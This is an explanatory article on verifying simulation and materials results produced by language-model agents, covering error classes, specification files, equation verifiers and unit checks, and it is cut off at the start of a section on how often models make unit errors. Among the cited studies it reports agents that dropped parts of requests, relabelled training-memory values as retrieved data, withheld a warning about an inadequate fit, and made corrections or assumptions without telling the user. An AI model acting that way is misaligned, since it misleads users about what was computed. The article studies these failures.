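# Checking the physical consistency of scientific results produced by language-model agents

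## What a physical consistency check is

A physical consistency check tests a condition that any physically correct result must meet. For example, densities must be positive, and the two sides of an equation must have the same units. If a well injects a million kilograms of carbon dioxide into a sealed layer of rock, the layer must hold a million kilograms more at the end. Scientists have long run such checks on their own calculations, often in their heads. Now the checks need to be written as code, because language models have started to do the calculations. An agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling tools or running code. It can query a database, run a simulation and return a table that looks correct but is wrong.

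Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025), in *AGAPI-Agents*, gave their materials agent one plain-language prompt for a defect analysis of gallium nitride, the semiconductor in blue LEDs, with aluminium replacing some of the gallium. The agent used a planner–executor–summariser pipeline, with a single model running all three phases. In the planner phase, the model broke the request into steps and worked out which depended on which. In the executor phase, it issued tool calls, which are structured messages that name a database or program and supply its arguments, and collected the results. In the summariser phase, it assembled the results into text and a table. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical scientific agent as also having a memory and a separate verifier, which examines intermediate results before the agent builds on them.

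The gallium nitride job took ten operations. The agent searched a database, found five crystal forms and picked the most stable. It doubled that crystal's repeating cell to get four gallium and four nitrogen atoms, then replaced one gallium atom with aluminium. A machine-learned force field moved the atoms to their resting positions. Further tools simulated an X-ray pattern, predicted the formation energy, stiffness and band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can conduct), and computed the electronic bands. The last two operations produced the summary and the table.

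Arithmetic alone is enough to check some of these results. This crystal's repeating cell has four atoms, so the doubled cell must have eight, and replacing one gallium atom in four with aluminium must give 25% aluminium. A file that lists nine atoms for the doubled cell is wrong, regardless of the rest of the table. The band gap is harder to check because its value depends on the method used to calculate it.

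### Density functional theory, functionals and databases

Most computed materials data come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum method. DFT describes a solid through its electron density, a single function of position, whereas an exact treatment would have to track how every electron relates to every other. This reduces the computation enough for researchers to run DFT on many thousands of crystals.

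Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the electrons' interaction energy in the theory. Each calculation uses an approximation instead, called a functional, and the choice of functional shifts results systematically. When Lee and colleagues compared database band gaps with experiment, the mean error was 1.42 eV for OptB88vdW, 0.48 eV for MBJ and 0.27 eV for HSE06, though the HSE06 figure is based on only six materials and the others on fifty or more. Two calculations can therefore differ by about as much as the band gap of silicon, roughly 1.1 eV, even if neither contains a mistake.

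A materials database stores the results of many such calculations, done with the same general method. The Materials Project covers more than 200,000 crystalline materials, typically using a functional called PBE+U, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026). *The JARVIS Infrastructure is All You Need for Materials Design* (2025) reports more than 80,000 materials in JARVIS-DFT, the database that the gallium nitride agent searched. AFLOW has entries for about 3.9 million compounds, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025). The DFT properties in these databases are computed, so an agent that copies a value correctly also copies the functional's error.

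### Where an error can enter

Errors can begin when an agent misinterprets the request. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPLocalAgent 1.0*, tested an agent for particle-collider simulations on 96 cases with ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty requests. In 57 of them, a workflow reached the approval stage after the system had dropped part of the request, replaced it with a default or reinterpreted it. The system sometimes reduced a scan over several energies to a single run. The cases were deliberately hard, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use, but the same kind of failure can occur with ordinary requests.

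An error can also enter when the agent chooses a tool. The gallium nitride agent had two band-gap predictors, one trained on MBJ values and one on OptB88vdW values. An agent that reports only the OptB88vdW prediction has picked the less accurate reference, but has done nothing a program would flag. An agent can also pass the wrong arguments to the right tool. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to measure how far lithium ions move in a battery electrolyte. In the simplest configuration, 99 of 100 scripts used an option that subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions, but the task required subtracting the average motion of the whole system. The scripts were valid and produced a number of the expected kind.

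The calculation may be too coarse. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports code that ran without exceptions but gave incorrect results because the agent kept too few quantum states in the approximation.

Lee and colleagues found that their agent reproduced database entries for band gaps and bulk moduli exactly. For 13 superconductors, however, the critical temperatures it reported differed from the retrieved values by 3.56 K on average, because it sometimes substituted a value learned in training. For well-known superconductors, the substituted value was often closer to experiment than the database's. This error is hard to classify because the number may be more accurate even though the table misstates its source.

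The last place an error can enter is interpretation. Park and colleagues' instructions required the agent to run a longer simulation whenever the quality of the line fitted to the ions' motion fell below a set threshold. In four runs the fit fell just short, and the agent reported the diffusivity anyway. In three of the reports it warned that the fit was inadequate. In the fourth it omitted the warning and so presented a provisional number as a finding.

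### Three questions about one result

People confuse three separate questions about a simulation: whether the program ran, whether its output obeys physics, and whether it answers the question asked. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a carbon dioxide storage failure that shows the difference. The request was to inject 2 kg/s for 1,460 days and then only monitor the site until day 3,650. Although the agent's input files specified 5 or 10 kg/s and continued injection past day 1,460, the simulations ran and passed the mass-balance check.

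The formula for the check explains the pass. The check computes a residual, the amount by which the result fails to balance:

$$r = \big[M(t) - M(0)\big] - \int_0^t q_{\text{sim}}\,dt'$$

Here $M$ is the stored mass and $q_{\text{sim}}$ is the injection rate in the simulation. The check accepts the result if $r$ stays within a tolerance. The expression does not include the requested rate. At 10 kg/s, the rock holds about 1.26 billion kilograms of injected gas by day 1,460 instead of the 252 million implied by the request, but the mass still balances exactly. To catch the error, a check has to compare the input file with the request.

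The fact that a simulation runs is even weaker evidence. In one case from *Autonomous Quantum Simulation*, the agent delivered a phase diagram that looked complete, but nearly every point was labeled "Unknown/Error". In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited simulation inputs written by three language models and found that 41–60% of those that ran differed from the expert version of the problem.

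Simulation science uses a different pair of terms, verification and validation. In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies defined verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of the mathematical model, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists unit consistency and conservation under verification, and most of the checks discussed here belong there. Validation needs measurements taken under conditions that match the intended use. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives the example of a traffic model, which should be tested against rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning.

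Comparison with a DFT database falls somewhere between the two. The reference value comes from outside the agent's calculation, but it is also calculated with DFT, so agreement does not rule out error from the functional.

Neither verification nor validation covers the injection failure. The solver handled its equations accurately, and the equations may describe real rock very well, but they described a different experiment from the one intended. Song and colleagues place their check before both verification and validation, because both depend on the input file matching what its author intended. That match is much less certain when an agent writes the file for a person than when the person writes it by hand. Singh and Vempati therefore use a scale of five levels, which starts with whether the model's output parses and ends with whether the calculation addresses the physics question. Their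 software covers the first four levels and leaves the fifth to the physicist.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues, whose agent system is called Paimon, sort errors into three classes. A benign error departs from the instructions without compromising the physics. A loud error crashes the run or gives an obviously unphysical result. A silent error lets the run finish with plausible output, but the physics is wrong.

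Their example is the time step in molecular dynamics, a method that simulates the motion of atoms in small steps of time. If the request specifies 2 femtoseconds (fs, millionths of a billionth of a second), an agent that sets 1 fs wastes computer time but does no harm. A step of 10 fs crashes the simulation, while a step of 3 fs lets it finish but corrupts the thermodynamics.

The margin looks absurdly thin until one works it out for a single bond. A carbon–hydrogen bond vibrates with a period $T$ of about 11 fs. Treat it as an ideal spring and advance it with the Verlet method, the common way to take the steps, and the ratio of its average kinetic energy to its average potential energy comes out as

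$$\frac{\langle K\rangle}{\langle U\rangle} = 1 - \left(\frac{\pi\,\Delta t}{T}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step. For a real spring the ratio is 1. A step of 1 fs gives 0.92, which is tolerable for many purposes, and a step of 3 fs gives 0.27. Past $T/\pi$, about 3.5 fs, the vibration grows without limit and the program fails. So 3 fs sits just inside the region where the run survives, which is the worst place to be. (At 2 fs the ratio is already 0.67. Park and colleagues' electrolyte procedure uses that step only while hydrogen carries the mass of tritium, which slows the bond down.)

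Repeating a short stretch of the run at 1 fs will reveal the time-step error, because the average energies will disagree. Park and colleagues' claim that silent errors leave no signal in the output, and that only inspecting the script can catch them, therefore seems too strong for the time step. It is closer to the truth for the lithium option, since the wrong setting yields a smooth curve and a believable number. A good part of designing checks is finding out which silent errors can be caught without inspecting the script.

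Silent errors are common enough to be worth checking for. Park and colleagues ran the full electrolyte calculation 30 times, and human experts graded each result. Twenty-two runs were clean, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud errors. A simpler set-up, in which one agent had all the tools, gave 17 passes, one loud error and 12 silent errors. These rates come from a single task and will not carry over to others, but in both set-ups the user would have missed nearly every error that mattered.

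### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

Every physical consistency check tests a necessary condition, one that physics requires any correct result to satisfy. A result that fails the check must be wrong, but a result that passes may still be wrong, because many wrong results also satisfy the condition, as the injection runs did. Inferring that a result is correct because it passes is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that the same problem applies even to agreement with observation, which can confirm a model only partially. The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion about software, that even when a code behaves as expected on many tests, nobody can prove that it has no algorithmic errors. Passing a check rules out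 some errors, and how many depends on the check.

A failure also needs careful interpretation, because the rule assumes that the check itself is sound. The check must read the right quantity in the right units, apply a law that holds for this system, and allow a tolerance wide enough for rounding. Call this assumption $A$. The rule is then "if $R$ and $A$, then $C$", so a failure shows only that at least one of $R$ and $A$ is false. For example, a mass balance written for a sealed reservoir will reject a correct simulation of a leaking one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes the same point about experiments, where a clash between theory and observation may come from a faulty instrument or a mistaken side assumption rather than an error in the theory.

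A check can therefore fail by rejecting a correct result, called a false alarm, or by accepting a wrong one, called a miss. Singh and Vempati's software raised a false alarm when an overly strict rule about output names blocked one of 43 correct workflows. Taverniers and colleagues fed 15 violations directly to their check functions, which caught them all, and the 14 checks that applied to the sound baseline raised no false alarms. They then put seven defects into simulation inputs, with the input checks switched off. Two of the seven ran to completion and passed. One was a negative rock density, which was missed because the output density check, working as written, covered only the fluid and no other check examined the rock's density.

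Miss and false-alarm rates determine what a pass is worth. If a fraction $p$ of an agent's results are wrong, and the check misses a fraction $m$ of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction $f$ of the correct ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If we count Paimon's four silent errors as wrong results, 13% of its 30 runs are wrong. A check that caught half of these errors and never raised a false alarm would accept 28 results, two of them wrong, reducing the chance that an accepted result is wrong to 7%. A second check would reduce it further only if it caught errors that the first missed, and two versions of the same mass balance will mostly miss the same errors.

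## Writing down the problem the result must solve

The mass balance in the carbon dioxide example could not catch the wrong injection rate because its formula does not include the requested rate. To catch such an error, someone must first write a specification, which states the request in a form that code can compare with an input file. The specification should exist before the first run, because a plausible result makes it tempting to assume that the simulation solved the intended problem.

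A plain-language request rarely specifies a simulation completely. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, built an agent around a simulator of underground flow. They had it describe one finished reservoir model at three levels of detail, then gave each description to a fresh agent. All three agents wrote simulations that ran and showed plausible flow, but the results deviated from the original model wherever a description left something open. All of the versions are physically acceptable, so only the person who wanted the simulation can decide which is right.

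When a task is incomplete, engineers ask the client or state an assumption. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes how an agent may instead start building the model and fill the gaps with assumptions it never states. These assumptions stay hidden unless the process requires them to be written down. In the paper's system, a separate agent therefore asks the engineer about missing or ambiguous details before modelling starts.

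### What a specification contains

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, specifies the problem in a file with six sections: the domain (the region of space to simulate), the governing equations, the boundary conditions (what happens at the edges), the initial conditions, the quantities to report and the tolerance. Material constants go with the equations. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SCICONVBENCH*, list nine items, with separate entries for the purpose of the study, material properties, numerical settings and options specific to the software. A separate entry for materials is worthwhile because wrong coefficients are the most common error in generated inputs.

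Suppose someone asks how warm the middle of a steel slab gets ten minutes after one face touches boiling water. A specification could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Slab, 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.10 m, one dimension |
| Equation | ρc ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x², no internal heat source |
| Material | k = 15 W/(m·K), ρ = 8,000 kg/m³, c = 500 J/(kg·K), all constant |
| Boundary conditions | T = 100 °C at x = 0; T = 20 °C at x = 0.10 m |
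| Initial condition | T = 20 °C throughout |
| Time span | 0 to 600 s, time-dependent |
| Requested quantity | T at x = 0.05 m and t = 600 s, in °C |
| Tolerance | 0.5 °C from the exact solution |

The problem is simple enough to solve by hand. With $\alpha = k/\rho c = 3.75\times10^{-6}$ m²/s and $L = 0.10$ m, the temperature at the middle is very nearly

$$T = 20 + 80\left[\frac{1}{2} - \frac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-\pi^2\alpha t/L^2}\right]$$

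which gives 54.5 °C at 600 s. Now change one entry at a time. Solving for the steady state gives 60.0 °C. Leaving out the condition on the cold face, which many programs take to mean that the face is insulated, gives 58.5 °C. A conductivity of 1 instead of 15 gives 20.3 °C. All of these lie between 20 and 100 °C, and energy balances in each, so neither a range check nor a conservation check would object. Only a comparison with the specification shows which one answers the question.

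A specification can have every entry filled in and still be wrong or allow more than one solution. Yang's software accepts a file if all six sections have content, the tolerance includes a number and the equations include a mathematical expression, so it would accept a file that gives the wrong conductivity for a slab. *MOOSEnger* (2026), which describes an agent for engineering simulations, includes a test problem on steady diffusion with no flow across any edge. Adding a constant to any solution of this problem gives another solution, so the specification also had to fix the average value.

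The problem statement doesn't have to specify the mesh (the grid of small cells on which the program solves the equations). *MOOSEnger* let the agent choose the mesh and stated the largest acceptable error instead. This works as long as the limit is tight enough that results from a poor mesh would exceed it.

### Reading the equations off an input file

Comparing an injection rate with a specification takes one line of code. Comparing equations is harder, because people can write the same equation in many ways. Song and colleagues solved this for MOOSE, an open-source platform for finite-element simulation. The finite-element method divides the domain into small cells and looks for the field that makes a set of integrals balance. For the slab, the balance is

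$$\int_\Omega \psi\,\rho c\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t}\,d\Omega + \int_\Omega k\,\nabla\psi\cdot\nabla T\,d\Omega - \int_{\partial\Omega}\psi\,k\,\nabla T\cdot\mathbf{n}\,d\Gamma = 0$$

Here $\Omega$ is the slab, $\partial\Omega$ is its surface, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the outward direction. The equation must hold for every weighting function $\psi$.

A MOOSE input file has a separate entry for each of these pieces. `HeatConductionTimeDerivative` adds the first integral and `HeatConduction` the second, while boundary entries fix temperatures or add surface terms. If the cold face has no entry, the surface integral there is zero, which is the equation for an insulated face. The problem is still valid, so forgetting the boundary condition causes no error message.

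Song and colleagues' verifier is deterministic and never runs the simulation. It looks up each entry in a table of 130 equation terms and 16 types of boundary condition, then finds the coefficients in the material settings. It uses these to list the terms, boundary and initial conditions, domain and time span, and to record whether the problem is steady. It then removes differences that don't affect the physics, for example by adding together the two parts of a split diffusion term, and compares the list with the reference item by item. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million, with a stricter limit for the domain and time span.

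Each comparison ends in one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or unresolved. A comparison is unresolved if the table lacks the entry, if the code cannot recover a value, or if the code cannot tell whether two different-looking formulas are equivalent. The whole input counts as satisfied only if every comparison is satisfied and no part of the input remains unread. In one report on an input by GPT-5.4, the verifier listed a violation because the diffusion coefficient for temperature was 1 instead of 30. It separately listed a heat-transfer condition that it could not check because the table did not include that type.

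A checker without a third verdict can pass faulty inputs. In *MOOSEnger*, a model judge compared ten inputs with their specifications and passed them all, but two failed when run. One was the problem with no flow across its edges, where the agent had included the constraint on the average value but configured it incorrectly. Song and colleagues' verifier does not model constraints, so it could not have marked that input satisfied. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) propose a check for particle physics that could also return "unresolved", but they have not yet tested it. It would compare the units, reference frames and other conventions of tools that pass data to each other.

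The method requires software whose input states the equations term by term. According to Song and colleagues, FEniCS, Firedrake, FreeFEM and FiPy also work this way, so the same comparison could be built for them. OpenFOAM, a popular package for fluid flow, does not expose its equations like this. DFT and molecular dynamics inputs mostly specify a method and its settings, while the equations stay inside the program. A check can still compare those settings with the specification, which would have caught the wrong injection rate, but it assumes that the program turns the settings into the right equations.

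### How often a running simulation solves the wrong problem

To measure this, Song and colleagues built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests, each with an input file written by an expert. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover porous flow, elasticity, plasticity and the evolution of material microstructure. The requests describe the physics in ordinary technical language, without using MOOSE's terms. A typical request is to simulate how a substance spreads through a one-metre square over two seconds, with one side held at zero concentration and a steady flow entering from the opposite side.

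Each model had one attempt, with no feedback. The GPT-6 models also wrote their own specification before writing the input, and a fixed script corrected parameter names and similar details in their files. The table gives each verdict as a rounded share of the inputs that ran.

| Model | Satisfied | Unresolved only | Violated | Inputs that ran, of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 19% | 41% | 145 |
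| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 12% | 59% | 112 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 7% | 60% | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 7% | 66% | 110 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 6% | 68% | 143 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 56% | 14% | 30% | 133 |

The criterion for "ran" was lenient, since an input qualified if it started solving or produced no error within two seconds. But the violation rate was similar among inputs that ran to completion, with 39–56% of those from the first three models violating the reference. Most of the errors were in the physics. Of the 180 violating inputs from those three models, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 a wrong boundary condition, with some overlap. Only seven differed solely in the domain or the time span.

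The GPT-6 results show that using a newer model does not necessarily fix the problem, and neither does asking it to write a specification first. However, the GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, and the rates describe first drafts. An agent that reasons, reads documentation and revises its work may do considerably better.

A violation matters only if it changes the answer, so Song and colleagues ran the first three models' inputs for 98 of the requests. They could compare 63 results from violating inputs with the expert's solution, and 56 of these were off by more than 1%. The median error was about twice the size of the solution. Of the 48 comparable results from satisfied inputs, 42 were within 1%. Two of the other six were off by about 100%, although their equations and coefficients were right. Both the model's mesh and the expert's were too coarse to capture a reaction layer 0.3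 mm wide. The verifier does not examine the mesh, so a satisfied verdict does not show that the mesh is fine enough.

### Testing the verifier

These rates are only as reliable as the verifier, so Song and colleagues tested it on altered copies of the expert files. First they made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable, reordering sections or splitting a term in two. The verifier accepted all of them, while a simpler check that compared the files entry by entry wrongly flagged 742.

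They then introduced 1,313 faults, such as a deleted term, a doubled coefficient or a reversed reaction sign. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 as violations, returned nine as unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation from the other 18. When the team ran a sample of the altered files in MOOSE, all 77 rewrites left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 comparable faults changed it.

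This is strong evidence for the kinds of fault the team thought to try. But each altered file contained only one deliberate change, and the verifier's table covered nearly every term in the expert files. Models write less predictable inputs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27 of the 145 inputs that ran had unresolved items and no violations, so a person would still need to check about one in five.

The comparison is also literal, so it flags an input that uses a different system of units or a mirrored geometry even if the physics is equivalent. One of the violating inputs that gave the right answer was such a false alarm, because the model had rewritten a stretched elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem.

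### When the specification is wrong

In MooseBench the reference came from an expert, but an agent at work usually has only the user's request and its own reading of it. Song and colleagues tested whether the verifier still helps without an expert reference. Each model extracted a specification from the request, wrote an input and then had one chance to repair it. In one version, the model was told only to review the input against the request and the extracted specification. In another, it received the verifier's report on how the input differed from that specification. The team then scored each repaired input against the expert reference by the weighted share of checks it satisfied, from 0 to 1.

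Compared with the self-review, the report lowered the scores of three of the seven models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna) by 0.018 to 0.048. It raised the scores of GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B by 0.024. For the other two models, the difference was too small to be sure of.

In the slab example, suppose a model writes the correct conductivity, 15, in the input but 1.5 in its specification. The verifier correctly reports that they disagree, and the model changes the 15 to 1.5. In 28 of the 35 inputs that got worse with GPT-5.4 mini, the model similarly removed a reported violation and introduced a real one. Checking whether the inputs ran would not have revealed the damage. With GPT-5.4, more inputs ran after repair with the report (143) than after the self-review (138), even though the report had lowered the average score.

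To confirm the cause, the team corrected the extracted specifications in three steps and changed nothing else. GPT-5.4's score with the report rose from 0.778 to 0.864, while its score with the self-review rose only from 0.815 to 0.826. The other two models showed the same trend.

With the expert specification, inputs repaired using the verifier's report scored 0.018 to 0.038 higher than those repaired through self-review, across all four models tested. GPT-5.4's inputs scored 0.811 at the start, 0.847 after self-review against the expert specification, and 0.884 with the verifier's report. About half of the improvement therefore came from having the right specification, and the rest from the verifier's comparison. The gains are modest, but they come from a single round of repair.

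### Who should write and approve it

A model can draft the specification, but the person who will rely on the result should approve it, because models still miss too many gaps to do this alone. Somasekharan and colleagues gave five models scientific requests with missing or contradictory details and let them question a simulated user. The best model, GPT-5.2, resolved 52.7% of the cases with missing details by asking questions. The best score in fluid mechanics was 29.8%. Numerical methods were among the choices the models most often failed to settle.

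Models also made corrections without mentioning them. When requests to solve differential equations contained a contradiction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a correct specification 31.5% of the time, but it never did so by raising the conflict with the user. If a silent correction is wrong, the user has no chance to object.

Automated checks can catch some errors in the problem specification. Yang gave a planning model 20 deliberately vague requests, including "k = 0.1, solve diffusion", where k could be a conductivity or a reaction rate. The model wrote the wrong equations for four of them. Checks on dimensions and physical plausibility caught all four. The system then corrected three, but the fourth needed human help. The sample is small, and Yang founded the company that develops the software. Yang acknowledges that the system's error bounds hold only if the specification is correct.

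The user can approve the draft much more easily if it separates what they stated from what the agent assumed. When Lie and colleagues asked their agent to consult them on important decisions, it proposed a default for each missing item, with a short reason. One default was a constant rock porosity, which the user replaced with a porosity that varied from place to place. Some details can be settled later. *MarkovSim* leaves some material parameters until the agent builds the model, which is reasonable as long as someone approves them then.

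Experts make mistakes too. While reviewing the MooseBench references, Song and colleagues found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign across 34 of the 220 files. With the wrong sign, a substance that should decay grows instead. Having a second person check a specification is worthwhile when it will be used for many runs.

Finally, the approved specification should include the values the simulator will use, including its defaults. Lie and colleagues found that choices left to the simulator's defaults never appeared in their agent's list of assumptions, since the agent had not made them. In MOOSE, a variable with no initial value starts at zero. If the slab's input left out the initial temperature, the middle would reach 51.7 °C instead of 54.5 °C, and the agent's list would not show why.

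## Checking units and dimensions

The steel slab's specification gives a unit for every number, but an agent can still lose or swap a unit while producing the final table. Code can catch many of these mistakes without being given the right answer.

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or time. A unit is an agreed amount of that quantity, such as the metre or the hour. The International System of Units (SI) has seven base dimensions: length, mass, time, temperature, electric current, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Every other dimension is a product of powers of these. The dimension of force, for example, is mass times length divided by time squared, so its exponents are 1 for mass, 1 for length and −2 for time.

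*Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (Habera and Zilian, 2026) represents each dimension as a list of seven exponents. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, dividing subtracts them, and squaring a quantity doubles them. Two quantities can be added or compared only if their lists are identical.

### Testing one formula

The slab's equation is $\rho c\,\partial T/\partial t = k\,\partial^2 T/\partial x^2$. Only four of the seven exponents matter here:

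| Quantity | Unit | Length | Mass | Time | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | kg/m³ | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | J/(kg·K) | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| ∂T/∂t | K/s | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Left side (sum) | W/m³ | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| k | W/(m·K) | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| ∂²T/∂x² | K/m² | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right side (sum) | W/m³ | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The two sums agree, so the equation passes. If an agent leaves out $c$, the left side becomes −3, 1, −1, 1 and the equation fails. With Pint, a Python library for quantities with units, the test takes a few lines:

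```python
import pint
u = pint.UnitRegistry()
rho = 8000 * u.kg / u.m**3
c = 500 * u.J / (u.kg * u.K)
k = 15 * u.W / (u.m * u.K)
left = rho * c * u.K / u.s
right = k * u.K / u.m**2
assert left.dimensionality == right.dimensionality
```

The numbers play no part in the comparison, so a conductivity of 1 instead of 15 would also pass.

Software can run the same test on equations written without units. FEniCSx, a finite-element package, stores an equation as a graph of operations. Habera and Zilian's program goes through this graph and attaches a unit to each variable. It divides by a length at each gradient and multiplies by a volume at each integral over a three-dimensional domain. The package's equation language has no time derivative, so for the slab the user would have to add the time scale by hand.

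Some compilers check dimensions before the program runs. In an example from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), the compiler accepts $F - ma$ but rejects the expression if the programmer replaces acceleration with velocity.

### Where the unit gets lost

The safest approach is to calculate with numbers that carry their units, using a library such as Pint. The unit is lost when a number leaves the library, for example when the agent writes a bare `15` into a simulator's input file. *From Code to Figure* (2026) describes a simulation code that uses Boost.Units, a C++ library, to check dimensions during compilation. Production builds switch the check off and use plain numbers. The check still covers their formulas, because both builds come from the same source code, but neither build can detect that a number in an input file is in the wrong unit.

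NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two programs used different units. As Habera and Zilian recount, the ground software produced values in pound-force-seconds, but the navigation system was designed to take newton-seconds. Both units measure impulse, so a dimension check alone would have passed the values. The receiving program needed the unit along with each value so that it could multiply by 4.45 to convert to newton-seconds.

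An agent's tools can avoid the gap by requiring a unit with each value. A tool schema, the description of the arguments a tool accepts, might define temperature as a single number and leave the unit to the documentation. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write each quantity as a name, a value and a unit. For every step, a deterministic verifier repeats the calculation, checks that the values agree to within one part in 100,000, and uses Pint to compare the units. The method is weakest at the start, where a small language model copies the given quantities from the question. It copied all of them correctly in 95.2% of validation cases. In the rest, the verifier would check later steps against incomplete or incorrect quantities.

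A third approach is to read units from finished text. Builders of scientific databases often have to do this because their data are in published papers. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) uses fixed rules to convert each extracted unit to a standard one, and *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) uses Pint to normalise extracted values before scoring them. This approach fails when the unit is in a table heading, away from the number. The conversion can also go wrong. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) report in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* that their first pipeline changed unit labels without converting the numbers.

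Text parsers also raise false alarms. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) scored five models with a parser that accepted `1.494e4` but not `1.494 x 10^4`. On questions written in scientific notation, the models appeared to get 0.5–35% right. After a fixed rule rewrote the notation, the scores were 89–99.6%. If an agent keeps values and units together in its tool results, it needs a text parser only to compare the finished table with those results.

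### Per atom, per formula unit or per cell

Suppose a database lists the formation energy of gallium nitride as −0.571 eV per atom. The formation energy is the energy of the compound relative to its separate elements. A formula unit of GaN has two atoms, and one electronvolt per particle is 96.485 kJ per mole of particles, so

$$-0.571\ \tfrac{\text{eV}}{\text{atom}} \times 2\ \tfrac{\text{atoms}}{\text{formula unit}} = -1.142\ \tfrac{\text{eV}}{\text{formula unit}}$$

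$$-1.142 \times 96.485 \approx -110\ \text{kJ per mole of formula units}$$

The crystal's repeating cell has four atoms, which gives three equally valid ways to state the energy:

| Basis | eV | kJ/mol |
|---|---|---|
| Atom | −0.571 | −55.1 |
| Formula unit | −1.142 | −110.2 |
| Cell | −2.284 | −220.4 |

A count of atoms has no dimension, so all three values in eV have the dimension of energy. Six of the nine ways to pair the three numbers with the three labels are wrong, and a dimension check passes all six. The check does catch a direct conversion from eV to kJ/mol, because kJ/mol has an exponent of −1 for amount of substance. The code has to multiply by Avogadro's constant first. But the unit kJ/mol does not show whether the moles are of atoms, formula units or cells.

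Habera and Zilian point out that the number of base dimensions depends on what one wants to describe. A developer can therefore define `atom`, `formula_unit` and `cell` as extra base units in Pint. Converting between them then requires an explicit factor, which code can calculate from the chemical formula or the structure file. The factor varies by compound, since GaN has 2 atoms per formula unit and Al₂O₃ has 5. If a formation energy was labelled with the wrong one of these units, its conversion will still look correct. To catch that error, the code has to recalculate the energy from the total energies of the crystal and its elements, or compare it with a database entry whose units are known.

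### Errors that pass a dimension check

Several other common errors also leave the dimensions unchanged, and each needs a second check.

| Error | Example | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2π | Cycles per second stored as radians per second | Run a case with a known frequency |
| Factor of 2 | Two conventions for the same crystal coefficient | Test an equation that links it to other reported values |
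| Different quantity, same dimension | Torque in N·m reported as energy in J | Compare the quantity's name with the source or specification |
| Wrong value, right unit | 3,630 m instead of 36.3 m | Recalculate from the inputs |
| Wrong prefix | Carbon's molar mass given as 12 kg/mol | Look up the atomic mass, 0.012 kg/mol |
| Wrong zero point | 54.5 °C stored as 54.5 K | Compare with the slab's limits, 20–100 °C |

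Manoj and colleagues show how an equation can expose a unit error. Their pipeline had extracted a piezoelectric coefficient, which measures how much a crystal deforms in an electric field, as 10.73 pm/V. The same paper gave a related coefficient of 5.16 C/m² and a stiffness of 25 GPa. These are linked by $e = 2dc$, so

$$d = \frac{5.16}{2 \times 25\times10^{9}} \approx 103\times10^{-12}\ \text{m/V} = 103\ \text{pm/V}$$

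The extracted value was about ten times too small because the paper had used units of 10⁻¹¹ C/N, and 1 pm/V equals 10⁻¹² C/N. The two units have the same dimension, so the mistake could only be found by using the equation.

Errors that confuse two quantities of the same dimension are harder to catch with code. *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (Liu, Booth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model gave 2.55 Å as an alloy's lattice constant, the edge length of its repeating cell. The number was the length of the Burgers vector, the distance a crystal defect shifts the atoms. Both quantities are lengths of a few ångströms, and the model had converted the value correctly from nanometres.

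Zi and colleagues trained a second model to catch such errors. They altered correct steps in ways that still passed the verifier, for example by swapping the initial and final velocities and recalculating the result, and trained the second model to prefer the originals. On physics and chemistry problems, using both the verifier and the second model improved scores by 3.6% on average over the model alone. The verifier also checks arithmetic, so the improvement can't be credited to unit checks alone.

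### How often models make unit errors

Published rates range from almost zero to more than a third, partly because researchers count different things.

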